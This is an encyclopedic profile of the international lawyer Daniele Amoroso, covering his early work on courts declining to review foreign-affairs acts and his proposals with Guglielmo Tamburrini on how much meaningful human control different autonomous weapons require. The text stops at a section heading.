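# Daniele Amoroso, international lawyer and scholar of autonomous weapons

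## Training and early work in international law, 2008 to 2017

Daniele Amoroso is an Italian scholar of international law who teaches at the University of Cagliari. He is best known for his work on autonomous weapons systems (AWS), which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. Most accept that people must keep some control over them but disagree about how much. Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, of the University of Naples Federico II, have proposed that the level of control should depend on the weapon and how a force uses it. Amoroso has also sat on a NATO working group and an Italian defence ministry commission.

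Before turning to weapons, Amoroso spent most of the decade to 2017 writing about judges, particularly those who refuse to rule on what their governments do abroad.

### Education and posts

Amoroso's curriculum vitae, signed in February 2024, begins with a doctorate in law and economics, which he took from January 2008 to January 2011 at the Istituto di Scienze Umane, a graduate institute in Florence and Naples (Amoroso 2024). The public record does not show where he took his first degree. He was a visiting fellow at Leiden Law School in the Netherlands in 2010, according to the biography published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Amoroso is a member of ICRAC, an association of academics that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons.

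The curriculum vitae then lists no post for almost seven years, until he became associate professor of international law at Cagliari on 30 December 2017. During this gap he gave papers at a Yale workshop on international law in domestic courts in 2013 and at a research forum of the European Society of International Law in 2015. He also sat on the board of a doctoral course in economic law at Naples Federico II, and that university's repository holds a paper of his from 2013. The board membership and the repository paper suggest a continuing tie with Naples, though not necessarily a job there.

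Lexxion's *Daniele Amoroso*, a speaker's biography from a legal publisher that mentions teaching in 2025, gives his rank as associate professor of international and EU law. It is the most recent clear statement of his rank and the best one to rely on. ICRAC's page has "Professor" at the top and "Associate Professor" in the text underneath. The University of Cagliari (2026) calls him "Prof. Daniele Amoroso" in a document about *The Law of Hybrid Threats*, a book he is editing with Diego Mauri and Pierfrancesco Rossi, but associate and full professors both go by "Prof." in Italy.

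Alongside these posts, he is associate editor of the *Italian Yearbook of International Law*. He also reports on Italian judgments for an Oxford University Press database of international law in domestic courts, and by 2024 he was running the Italian team jointly with Riccardo Pavoni. According to ICRAC's biography, he also chaired a group on international law in domestic courts within the Italian Society of International and EU Law. Through this work he regularly deals with cases in which national judges apply international law or decline to, and his early research was based on such cases.

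### Courts that decline to rule on foreign affairs

VIAF, a catalogue that combines national libraries' records, lists Amoroso's doctoral thesis as *Insindacabilità delle questioni politiche e diritto internazionale dell'economia* (roughly, "The non-justiciability of political questions and international economic law"). Massimo Iovane supervised the thesis, and Sandro Staiano coordinated the doctoral programme.

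A question is non-justiciable when a court holds that judges should not answer it, however good the claimant's case may be. American lawyers speak of the political question doctrine, while lawyers in the civil law tradition of continental Europe speak of the political act doctrine. Foreign policy is the classic subject of both. The doctrines also matter for economics because governments conclude trade treaties and impose sanctions as acts of foreign policy, and an exporter who loses money as a result may well want a judge to check whether the government acted lawfully.

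After the thesis, Amoroso wrote a monograph on what he calls judicial abdication in foreign affairs, and an article that went through at least two versions. *Judicial Abdication in Foreign Affairs and the International Rule of Law* (Amoroso, 2013) came first, and *Judicial abdication in foreign affairs and the effectiveness of international law* (Amoroso, 2015) was the published version, in the *Chinese Journal of International Law*. The two abstracts are nearly identical, but the later title fits better because the argument starts from effectiveness. Amoroso calls judicial abdication "a major hurdle to domestic implementation of international law". This reflects a familiar view among international lawyers. International law has no police force and few courts that an ordinary person can reach, so a treaty often has practical effect only when a national judge applies it. If the judge declines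 to review the government's conduct, the government decides for itself whether it has met its obligations.

The article's main analytical move is to compare legal systems and split the doctrine up. Amoroso finds that it operates in three ways:

- as a limit on jurisdiction, where the court has no power to hear the case at all;
- as an argument about justiciability, where the court has the power but regards the question as unfit for a legal answer;
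- as prudential self-restraint, where the court could answer and thinks it wiser not to.

Italy's code of administrative procedure limits courts' jurisdiction by barring challenges to acts that the government performs in the exercise of political power. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the US Supreme Court's list of what makes a question political includes both the lack of usable legal standards and the risk of embarrassment when different branches of government give different answers. The list combines a claim about the law with one about tact, which suggests how easily the reasons are confused.

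Separating them matters because they fail in different ways. A court that lacks jurisdiction cannot hear the case, however willing it is, unless the legislature changes the statute or a constitutional court reads it narrowly. A court that finds no legal standard is wrong if a treaty supplies one. Embarrassment is a matter of degree, and its weight should depend on the facts of the case.

Amoroso concludes that all the arguments for abdication are either groundless or overestimated, and that there are more workable ways to balance judicial control against the government's prerogatives. "Overestimated" is easier to defend than "groundless", and it is enough for his conclusion. Foreign ministries do know more than judges about what is happening in other countries, and a badly timed judgment can spoil a negotiation. But these points don't justify abdication, because a court can accept the government's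 account of the facts abroad and still decide for itself what the treaty requires. It can also hear sensitive evidence in private.

Amoroso wrote about the extradition case of Cesare Battisti while the events were fresh. Italian courts had convicted Battisti, a former member of a far-left armed group, of four murders committed in the late 1970s. He fled, eventually to Brazil, and Italy requested his extradition. In 2009 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court found that the extradition would be lawful but left the final decision to the president. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva refused it on 31 December 2010, his final full day in office. The Brazilian government relied on a clause in the extradition treaty between the two countries that allowed refusal where there was good reason to think that a person's political opinions or personal circumstances would make his situation worse. Italy returned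 to the court, but in June 2011 a majority of the judges declined to review the president's decision, which they treated as an act of sovereignty, and Battisti was released.

Amoroso (2011), in *Insindacabilità degli atti politici e legittimità del diniego di estradizione*, devoted fourteen pages to the Battisti case in an Italian human rights journal. The title pairs two separate issues, whether political acts escape judicial review and whether a state may refuse extradition on humanitarian grounds. Brazil may or may not have had good grounds to refuse. Because the court declined to review the refusal, no independent body tested it against the treaty, even though the treaty contained a test. The court's restraint gave Battisti little lasting protection. In December 2018 another president, Michel Temer, ordered his extradition, and within about a month he was in an Italian prison.

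Two of Amoroso's shorter pieces covered subjects closer to armed conflict. A 2016 book chapter deals with compliance with human rights law by armed opposition groups and foreign fighters in Syria and Iraq. This is a difficult subject because rebels, unlike states, do not sign human rights treaties, yet they may run the courts and prisons in a city they hold. A 2017 chapter examines Crimea's claim to self-determination, the claim that its people had a right to decide their own political status, including by leaving Ukraine. Its subtitle includes the phrase "policy-oriented perspective", which usually refers to a Yale school of thought that treats law as a decision-making process and assesses decisions by the values they serve. Also in 2017, Amoroso lectured on a Red Cross course for legal advisers to the Italian armed forces and published his first articles on autonomous weapons.

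### The terms of the debate on autonomous weapons

States have never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. The definition given at the start, which the US Department of Defense has used since 2012, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon can meet this definition without being intelligent. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect incoming missiles and fire at them by itself, qualifies even though a sailor can switch it off. The British Ministry of Defence's definition was much narrower. Under its 2017 doctrine, an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action on that basis. No weapon then in service could do this, so the Royal Navy's own Phalanx guns counted only as automated, and a ban based on the British definition would not have removed any existing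 weapons.

Much of the legal argument depends on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how armed forces fight. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break the other rules. Proportionality requires a judgement about values, which a sensor does not supply, whereas distinction can sometimes look like a recognition problem that engineers might hope to solve.

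The phrase "meaningful human control" (MHC) entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. It means that humans keep real control over the selection and attack of targets. An operator with two seconds to approve whatever appears on a screen has only nominal control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that American policy uses different wording: the Pentagon's directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves room for the level to be very low. The directive also calls for weapons that complete an engagement within the time commanders and operators intended, or else break it off or seek further human input.

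Diplomats have argued over these terms mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states held informal expert meetings on AWS in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work more formally. CCW decisions require consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

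## The turn to autonomous weapons and the first work with Guglielmo Tamburrini, 2016 to 2018

Amoroso's first articles on autonomous weapons came out in September and October 2017, before the GGE held its first meeting in Geneva that November. He wrote the September article with Guglielmo Tamburrini, who had worked on the ethics of robots for more than a decade.

### How the collaboration began

Tamburrini is a philosopher who took his doctorate in philosophy at Columbia University in 1987 and became professor of philosophy of science and technology at Naples Federico II, in the department of electrical engineering and information technology. According to *Guglielmo Tamburrini*, a biography published by SZN, a marine biology institute in Naples, he coordinated ETHICBOTS, the first European project on the ethics of robotics, from 2005 to 2008, and has belonged to ICRAC since 2012. Nexa, a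 research centre in Turin, reports that he has since retired from his chair and is a research associate at Federico II.

Tamburrini had already published two relevant chapters. In 2013 he and Edoardo Datteri wrote about robotic weapons and democratic decision-making, particularly the American use of drones in Libya in 2011. The Obama administration had told Congress that it needed no authorisation to continue that campaign, partly because so few Americans were in danger. His 2016 chapter appeared in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection edited by Bhuta, Beck and colleagues that grew out of a workshop near Florence in April 2014. It contrasts two ways of judging these weapons by their results. A narrow appraisal covers effects on the battlefield, such as whether fewer civilians die by mistake, while a wide one also includes arms races, easier wars and threats to nuclear stability.

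The public record does not show how the two men met or why Amoroso took up the subject. Both had ties to Naples Federico II. ICRAC lists a paper by Amoroso at the STS Italia conference, a meeting on the social study of science and technology held in Trento in November 2016. *Robotics in everyday-life sociotechnical environments*, by Agodi and Picardi, describes the conference's robotics session, which two of Tamburrini's Naples colleagues convened. Tamburrini publicised the session in an email that De Martin forwarded to a mailing list (*Congresso STS Italia track sulla robotica*, 2016).

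There is little evidence that the collaboration began at Trento. The session there was about robots in everyday life and was one of about twenty. *Sociotechnical Environments*, the proceedings edited by Crabu, Giardullo and colleagues (2017), contains fifty papers, none by Amoroso or Tamburrini.

Their earlier interests are a more convincing link. Datteri and Tamburrini had looked at democratic control over war when robots do the fighting, while Amoroso had spent years studying how governments escape judicial control when they act abroad. The joint article has a long passage on parliaments and war powers.

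Its philosophical framework probably came from Tamburrini. On 12 January 2017, eight months before publication, he gave a lecture on merging duty-based and consequence-based reasons and on what this implies for MHC. The lecture, *Ethical and legal reasons for banning Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Tamburrini 2017), was part of a winter course run by ISODARCO, a school on disarmament. Its title already mentions legal reasons, though, so he and Amoroso may have been working together by then.

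### Arguments from duty

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (2017) with the legal status of meaningful human control (MHC). Some lawyers had wondered whether MHC was becoming customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and believe they must do. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it was not, because little more than two dozen states had endorsed MHC, most of those states could not build autonomous weapons, and they disagreed about what MHC required. They instead derive the requirement from law that already binds states.

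They first discuss the duty-based (deontological) arguments, which concern what commanders owe to others and what potential victims can claim as a right, regardless of any good an attack might do.

One such argument is that the machines cannot comply with IHL. A weapon would have to recognise surrender, injury and deception in confused surroundings, and weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The example given of this weighing is a commander who judges an attack proportionate but holds back because killing civilians would damage the troops' morale. It gives the argument only weak support, because the commander has already found the attack lawful. Going ahead would be poor military judgement, but a machine that did so would not break the proportionality rule.

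Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the accountability gap with a more elaborate hypothetical. Tests show that an autonomous aircraft fails to recognise certain civilian buildings in 5% of cases, but the manufacturer falsifies the figure to 0.5% to win the contract. The defence secretary leaves the failure rate out of the instructions and only advises great caution near civilian objects. A commander interprets this advice loosely and sends the aircraft over a sparsely populated area, where it bombs a hospital. The manufacturer, the defence secretary and the commander have all behaved badly, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to charge any one of them with a war crime.

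Much the same could happen with a defective guided bomb. The unpredictability they describe is what is new about autonomy. War crimes require a guilty state of mind, so a commander who could not foresee what the weapon would do has a strong defence. The doctrine of command responsibility, under which superiors answer for crimes they fail to prevent, does not help much because it assumes effective control over the subordinate.

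The argument from human dignity comes in two versions. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that killing is arbitrary unless a person has made a considered decision to do it, since only people can appreciate the value of a life. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, starts from the victim, who cannot appeal to the humanity of whoever is on the other side.

Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that their arguments have limits. Engineers may one day build a weapon that complies with IHL, so the compliance argument supports a moratorium but not a permanent ban. The arguments from accountability and dignity do not depend on the state of technology, but they apply only where people may be hurt, so they give no reason to forbid an attack on a military satellite or a fight between two unmanned submarines.

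### Arguments from consequences

Supporters of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, expect them to aim better than soldiers and to hold fire more readily, because a robot need not protect itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer with Tamburrini's wide appraisal. The case for permitting the weapons depends on little changing outside the battlefield, but they expect an arms race, accidental conflicts between machines, and the spread of the weapons to terrorists and repressive governments. Fast swarms might even destroy an enemy's nuclear arsenal before the enemy could retaliate. They conclude that these dangers outweigh the lives saved, but don't estimate either.

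They also expect autonomous weapons to make war easier to start. Voters' dislike of soldiers' deaths gives parliaments a reason to restrain governments. They cite Syria in 2013, when the British and American governments gave up plans for military action in the face of public and parliamentary opposition. The example is awkward for their argument because this opposition formed even though the plans were for limited strikes from a distance, with few Western lives at risk.

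There is also a legal objection, which is that a state's right to go to war depends on grounds such as self-defence or Security Council authorisation, not on its choice of weapon. The authors accept this but point to the UN Charter's broader purpose of maintaining peace, which they think a permissive policy would contravene. That is a lot to infer from a statement of purposes. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that existing law contained no comprehensive prohibition even of nuclear weapons.

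The authors concede that these arguments, too, have limits. Export controls might keep the weapons from terrorists, and a purely defensive system may not be destabilising. States could deal with much of the danger through restrictions short of a full ban.

### The confluence model

The two sets of reasons can conflict. Suppose that a weapon kills people more accurately than soldiers do and has no effect on international stability. An argument from consequences may favour using it, while the arguments from accountability and dignity forbid it. The authors' "confluence model" settles such conflicts with two rules:

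- where an argument from duty applies, nothing can override its conclusion;
- where none applies, wide consequences decide.

The authors call the latter their default rule, which is separate from the default rule on levels of control that they proposed after 2019.

They justify this ranking on legal grounds. International law has a small class of peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, such as the prohibitions of genocide and torture, which states cannot set aside even by treaty. If the basic rules of IHL, human rights law and international criminal law belong to this class, they outrank other considerations under existing law, and nobody has to settle the philosophical dispute between duty and consequences first. This elegant argument is perhaps the clearest sign of what Amoroso, as a lawyer, added to Tamburrini's framework.

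Amoroso and Tamburrini call the premise "relatively unproblematic" and cite two UN reports without arguing for it in detail. It has held up well for IHL, whose basic rules the UN's International Law Commission included in an illustrative list of peremptory norms in 2022. But the list does not name human dignity or individual criminal responsibility, on which the two most durable arguments from duty depend, and it does name the prohibition of aggression, which they place among the consequences in their model. They could answer that autonomous weapons only make aggression likelier, whereas a machine that kills a person violates a duty directly. The distinction between breaking a rule and making a breach likelier is reasonable, but it does not follow from a norm's peremptory status.

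They illustrate what the model adds with the example of unmanned vehicles that track nuclear submarines. A 2016 British Pugwash report by Sebastian Brixey-Williams had predicted that such vehicles could undermine submarines' stealth within a decade. They would need autonomy because remote-control signals travel badly through salt water. Following a submarine injures nobody, so no duty applies and the decision depends on the consequences. Missile submarines matter to nuclear deterrence because they are hard to find, so a country that strikes first cannot expect to destroy them and must expect retaliation. If vehicles could follow them continuously, retaliation would be less certain, and each side would have more reason to strike early. The model therefore supports prohibiting such vehicles.

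The reasoning about deterrence is sound if the forecast is right. But a vehicle that only follows a submarine does not engage a target, so it is doubtful whether it counts as an autonomous weapon under the definition the authors adopt.

### Five levels of control

For weapons that can kill, the model has to say how much human control is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC, had set out in the volume that Bhuta and colleagues edited:

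- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack;
- **L2:** a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them;
- **L3:** a program selects a target and a person must approve the attack;
- **L4:** a program selects a target and a person has a limited but manageable time to veto the attack;
- **L5:** a program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

They added the word "manageable." Without it, a control that nobody can exercise would count as L4. For example, Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets, gives its operators a veto but only a split second to use it.

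They reject a single level for all weapons and consider three kinds of weapon separately. Border sentry guns such as South Korea's Super aEgis II can detect and shoot intruders unaided. The arguments from duty rule out L5 for these guns but would permit L4. The authors still recommend L3, because a guard at a fixed post has time to approve each shot and waiting does not endanger friendly troops.

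Britain's Brimstone missile can follow a laser to a target a person has picked, or search a set area for armoured vehicles by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini require L4 for the search mode. Before each launch, operators must judge the types of target, the area and the period of operation, and they must be able to call off the attack if conditions change. The last condition is demanding because a veto requires a communication link, and a fire-and-forget missile is meant to work without further contact with its crew.

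Iron Dome may operate at L5 if officers define the protected area with IHL in mind. It attacks rockets, not people, and the authors expect no destabilising effects. If it does hit someone, they say, the officer who deployed it, the programmers and the manufacturers can be held responsible for their own faults. This is hard to reconcile with the hospital story, where faults all along the chain left nobody to charge with the crime. The narrower task may explain the difference, since a machine that only intercepts rockets in a fixed area is easier to predict. For similar systems mounted on vehicles, which may operate among civilians, the authors ask for at least L4 in cluttered surroundings.

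### Amoroso's own review of the arguments

The journal *Questions of International Law* invited Amoroso to contribute to a set of articles timed for the Geneva meeting, as its editors explain in *Coming Soon...?* (2017). His contribution came out on 31 October. Like the joint article, it lists Cagliari as his university, although according to his curriculum vitae his post there began two months later. He may have worked there earlier in some other capacity.

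Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons*, complains that campaigners for a ban tend to repeat their case when they should answer their critics. He then answers critics himself, including the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt. Schmitt had pointed out that some battlefields, such as the high seas, contain no civilians to distinguish from combatants. Amoroso replies that attackers must also spare enemies who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, and that such people can be found almost anywhere. He admits that the crew of a high-flying bomber cannot see a surrender either, but says the difference is that a person who attacks the defenceless can face trial.

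Schmitt had also suggested that commanders could program in advance how much civilian harm each type of target would justify. Amoroso objects that the military value of a tank changes during a battle and that proportionality applies until the attack is over. He argues that the weapon would still be under human control if people kept updating the figures, and that a machine updating them itself would need far more sophisticated judgement than Schmitt's scheme provides.

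Amoroso considers the accountability gap the campaign's most solid argument, and he gives most of his attention to proposals for closing it. The legal scholar Neha Jain had suggested convicting commanders who knew that a deployment was dangerous, even if they did not know in what way. Amoroso thinks this comes close to punishment without fault and risks scapegoating whoever was nearest. Making the state or the manufacturer pay would not replace punishing individuals. He thinks even perfect predictability would leave a gap, because the direct perpetrator disappears and anyone still responsible answers only for what a machine did. This last argument is the weakest, because if a commander can predict exactly what a weapon will hit, launching it looks much like firing any other weapon.

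Amoroso is much less convinced by the argument from dignity. He discusses it together with the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. He partly accepts the criticism that campaigners read conclusions into these principles without demonstrating them. He notes growing public and official hostility to machines that decide to kill, but concludes that the clause cannot justify a ban by itself and can only strengthen other arguments and put pressure on hesitant governments. Five weeks earlier, the joint article had treated dignity as one of the duties that nothing may override. The solo article cites the joint one approvingly but does not address the difference.

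### The Böll study and ICRAC

In 2017 Amoroso also took part in a Berlin workshop of a task force on new military technologies at the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party. A study followed in 2018, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which he wrote with Tamburrini, Sharkey, the political scientist Frank Sauer and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Its subtitle describes military AI as a "litmus test" for Germany's new foreign and security policy. Germany's governing parties had already promised that year to seek a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons outside human control.

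That December, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2018) widened the subject to armed drones and cyber weapons in *Le implicazioni etico-giuridiche delle nuove tecnologie robotiche ed informatiche in campo militare*, a paper for an Italian philosophy journal.

ICRAC does not say when Amoroso joined. Its biography of him mentions the Berlin workshop and his October 2017 article but not the 2018 study, which suggests that he joined in late 2017 or early 2018. Tamburrini and Sharkey were already members.

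## A proposal for how much human control each weapon needs, 2019 to 2021

In 2017 Amoroso and Tamburrini had chosen the right level of control for three kinds of weapon, one at a time. Two years later they wrote rules meant to cover any weapon, which states could put into a treaty. ICRAC published the rules in a working paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, in August 2019, the month the GGE met in Geneva. The paper observes that most delegations there wanted some human control but did not agree on what it should consist of. *Filling the Empty Box*, a shorter version from that September, describes MHC as "little more than an empty box". *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the fullest statement of their philosophical case.

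### Three roles for humans

The proposal starts from the purpose of human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini return to their three arguments from duty, about IHL, accountability and dignity, and derive from each a role that a person must keep. They call these roles the "fail-safe actor", the "accountability attractor" and the "moral agency enactor".

A human fail-safe actor stops a weapon that is about to hit civilians or cause excessive harm. People and machines fail in different ways, so a person can catch some of a machine's errors even if the machine does better on average. When researchers set out to fool image-recognition systems, the systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors hardly any person would make. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was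 false. Petrov had a few minutes to think, and someone with less time or poorer information may not catch a machine's errors.

The accountability attractor is someone a court could convict if the weapon did something that would otherwise be a war crime. Two philosophers had argued that autonomous weapons need not leave an accountability gap. Susanne Burri held that a conscientious commander would use the weapon only where she could tell that killing was permissible, and that a commander who used it elsewhere would be to blame. Johannes Himmelreich held that a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, giving some order would bring it about and withholding that order would prevent it.

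Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a commander must also have good reason to believe that the actual battle resembles the one she planned for. Their example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. In that time the enemy can move a radar next to a school. If the commander could not have foreseen this, the accountability gap remains.

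Some lawyers, including Rebecca Crootof, would make states pay for civilian harm caused by their autonomous weapons, even if no one was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation repairs a loss, while a criminal conviction punishes a person and marks the act as a wrong against the international community as a whole. They quote the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that international crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". This is a good argument against replacing trials with compensation, but it is no reason to deny victims the money, since states could adopt both.

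The moral agency enactor is the person who makes the decision to kill. Burri had argued that a robot no more disrespects its target than a lion disrespects the prey it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide to spare someone, and they want a person to face that choice. They follow the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that even in war, killing must be compatible with recognising the enemy as a person. But they ask only that life-and-death decisions be traceable to human intentions, and accept that some limited autonomy meets this condition. The dignity argument therefore does not by itself determine how late in an attack the human decision must come.

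The authors define these roles with almost no reference to arms races and accidental wars, which mattered in the confluence model where no duty applied. They return to these risks only at the end, where they point out that tying attacks to human reaction times would also slow the pace of war.

### Amoroso's 2020 monograph

Between the working paper and the 2021 article, Amoroso published *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law* (2020), a book of about 300 pages that examines the same three concerns in more legal detail.

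He devised a "legality test" for compliance with IHL, which sets out abstract types of situation and the conditions under which using an autonomous weapon in each would be lawful. He does not find the weapons unlawful in themselves. He sees the most trouble with proportionality in dynamic targeting, where forces attack targets they find during an operation. In deliberate targeting, they identify targets in advance, so people have more time to weigh the likely harm. The book also covers human rights law, including the use of autonomous weapons against rioters.

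The chapter on accountability focuses on criminal intent. Unless a specific rule provides otherwise, the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires intent and knowledge, and prosecutors could rarely prove that a programmer or commander meant a machine to commit a crime. They could more easily show that someone foresaw that civilians might die and accepted the risk, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. Amoroso thinks such cases are likely with autonomous weapons but agrees with the ICC that its statute does not cover them.

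This strengthens the reply to Burri. A commander who sends a weapon into a place she does not understand may well deserve blame and still escape conviction. The joint papers changed in the same direction. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini listed recklessness among the states of mind that could support a conviction, but in 2021 they listed only intent and knowledge. Other courts' case law narrows the gap. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for instance, held in the *Galić* case that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

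Amoroso also doubts that state responsibility is as simple a solution as some lawyers suppose. Its general rules do not require a guilty mind, but the specific rule a state has broken may require one.

The chapter on dignity departs furthest from his 2017 solo article, which found the dignity argument much weaker than the accountability argument. He now draws on Kant's idea that nobody may treat a person as a mere object, and on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. He concludes that the law requires human agency over targeting decisions, but that the type and degree of involvement depend on the circumstances. He also treats the Martens Clause as law, not only as an expression of ethics.

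Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, an international lawyer in Berlin, reviewed the book in 2021 and thought it was an outstanding contribution. She found the legality test helpful as a first orientation, though she granted that some readers might find its abstract scenarios too simple. She would have liked more on American, Chinese and Russian weapons projects, on networks of weapons that act together, on civil wars, and on the controversy over *dolus eventualis*. The last omission is the most serious, because the size of the accountability gap depends on that controversy.

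### Why the authors reject a single rule

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, a review article for roboticists, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) examine three policies that would each apply to all weapons.

The Dutch government, drawing on a 2015 report by two advisory councils, held that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack, by fixing the types of target, the area and the period of operation. The weapon would then carry out the rest of the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this can work in deliberate targeting if the surroundings are stable. It is much less suitable for dynamic targeting, where questions of distinction and proportionality may arise that nobody could have answered during planning. When the weapon operates among civilians, the state also has a duty of care that it can no longer act on, because its agents cannot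 influence what happens after launch.

The opposite extreme is a ban on all autonomy in targeting. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued for a pre-emptive ban on weapons that operate without MHC over "individual attacks". The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta proposed more specifically that a person should decide on each killing in real time, and that the weapon should be unable to proceed without that person's authorisation. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that such a policy would preserve all three human roles. They reject it because it would also outlaw Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German gun system that shoots down incoming shells and rockets. These weapons carry little risk for civilians when used as intended, and their legality had gone largely unchallenged.

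The remaining policy is supervision, in which an operator watches the weapon and can stop it. This suits many defensive systems, but as a general rule it would allow ever faster offensive weapons whose supervisors could not keep up. It would also worsen automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, because the supervisors' only task would be to overrule decisions the machine had already made. The authors think requiring human approval for every attack (L3) carries a similar risk, so they do not want that as a universal rule either.

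### The if-then rules

In place of a single standard, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules of the form "if the weapon and its use have these properties, then this level of control applies". Three sets of properties matter:

- **What the mission is:** whether it is offensive or defensive, whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic, and whether the targets are people, occupied objects or empty ones.
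- **Where it takes place:** above all whether civilians or friendly forces are present, and whether the weapon may meet the enemy's own autonomous systems.
- **How the weapon works:** whether it loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict.

By default, a person must choose the targets, either unaided (L1) or from a program's suggestions (L2). States could agree on exceptions for specific weapons and uses, and the proposal includes some possible ones.

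| Weapon and use | Lowest acceptable control |
|---|---|
| Any weapon or use without an agreed exception | L1 or L2: a person chooses the target |
| Deliberate targeting | L3: a person approves each attack |
| Attacks on people or occupied objects where no civilians are present, as on the high seas or in a desert | L3: a person approves each attack |
| Purely defensive systems that attack objects such as rockets | L4: a person supervises and can stop the attack |

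The reasons for the L3 exceptions are partly practical. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, a poor communication link may carry too little data for an operator to choose among targets but enough to approve one. The operator can then check whether civilians have arrived or an enemy has surrendered. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm counts against any exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude L5, full autonomy after activation, unless the weapon operates within a time and area so narrow that every targeting decision is reliably traceable to a person.

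The default is stricter than the three arguments require. A weapon that destroys an empty radar station in a desert may not threaten anyone's dignity and may create little risk of a war crime, but it still needs L1 or L2 until states agree otherwise. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify this as a precaution against uncertainty about how the weapons will behave, and compare it to the precautionary principle in environmental law.

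In the 2021 article they say that a lower level of control should be allowed only if states find "by consensus" that it is sufficient. One state could then block a permission, whereas under the CCW one state can block a new restriction. A country that already relied on Iron Dome might have to seek consent to keep using it as designed. The authors expect negotiable exceptions to make a treaty more acceptable to military powers, but that is more plausible if the treaty contains the main exceptions from the start.

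Their treaty would also cover training and design. Soldiers would learn where a weapon is likely to fail. The weapon would have to explain why it recommends a target and present its data in a form operators can understand. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini thought deep neural networks mostly could not do this, and concluded that weapons which fail these requirements are incompatible with meaningful human control. This condition could exclude more AI weapons than the levels of control do, since it applies even when a person makes the final choice. States would also have to notify one another of proposed exceptions, and might have to keep records of each engagement for an international body to inspect if it suspected a breach.

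### Iron Dome and Brimstone

Iron Dome is a good candidate for an exception. It defends a fixed area against rockets, and it reacts to launches instead of searching for targets. Requiring a person to choose or approve each interception would make the people it protects less safe. The rules therefore allow L4.

In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini dropped the word "manageable" from the definition of L4, which now requires only that a supervisor keep the power to override the system and abort the attack. The new verdict on Iron Dome looks stricter than their 2017 one, which allowed L5, but the system's operators had no more time to override it than before.

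In a footnote to the working paper, the authors acknowledge that some defensive systems act too fast for people to follow. They suggest special design rules for these systems, such as requiring a display that uses colours to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. This might help an operator notice a pattern of errors and shut the system down, though it would seldom prevent a particular interception from going wrong.

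The recommendation for Brimstone changed more. In 2017 the authors required L4 when the missile searches a set area, or "kill box", by itself. From 2019 they advised against any exception to the default, under which a person must choose the targets.

Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast this mode with a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks. They count the salvo as L1 because the person who fires it has already chosen the whole group, even though the missiles may coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. In the kill box, the operator believes that suitable targets are present but has not picked them out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a "missing link" in the decision, but admit that the case is borderline. The difference seems to be one of degree. A small box that contains only a tank column the operator has just observed is very close to the salvo, and their allowance for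 tightly limited operations might cover it.

They also cite Brimstone's history. The original missile worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select targets by laser. This shows that a military user found the autonomous mode unacceptable in a war fought among civilians, but it is weaker evidence that the mode would be unacceptable in a tank battle in open country.

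### The Red Cross proposal and national reviews

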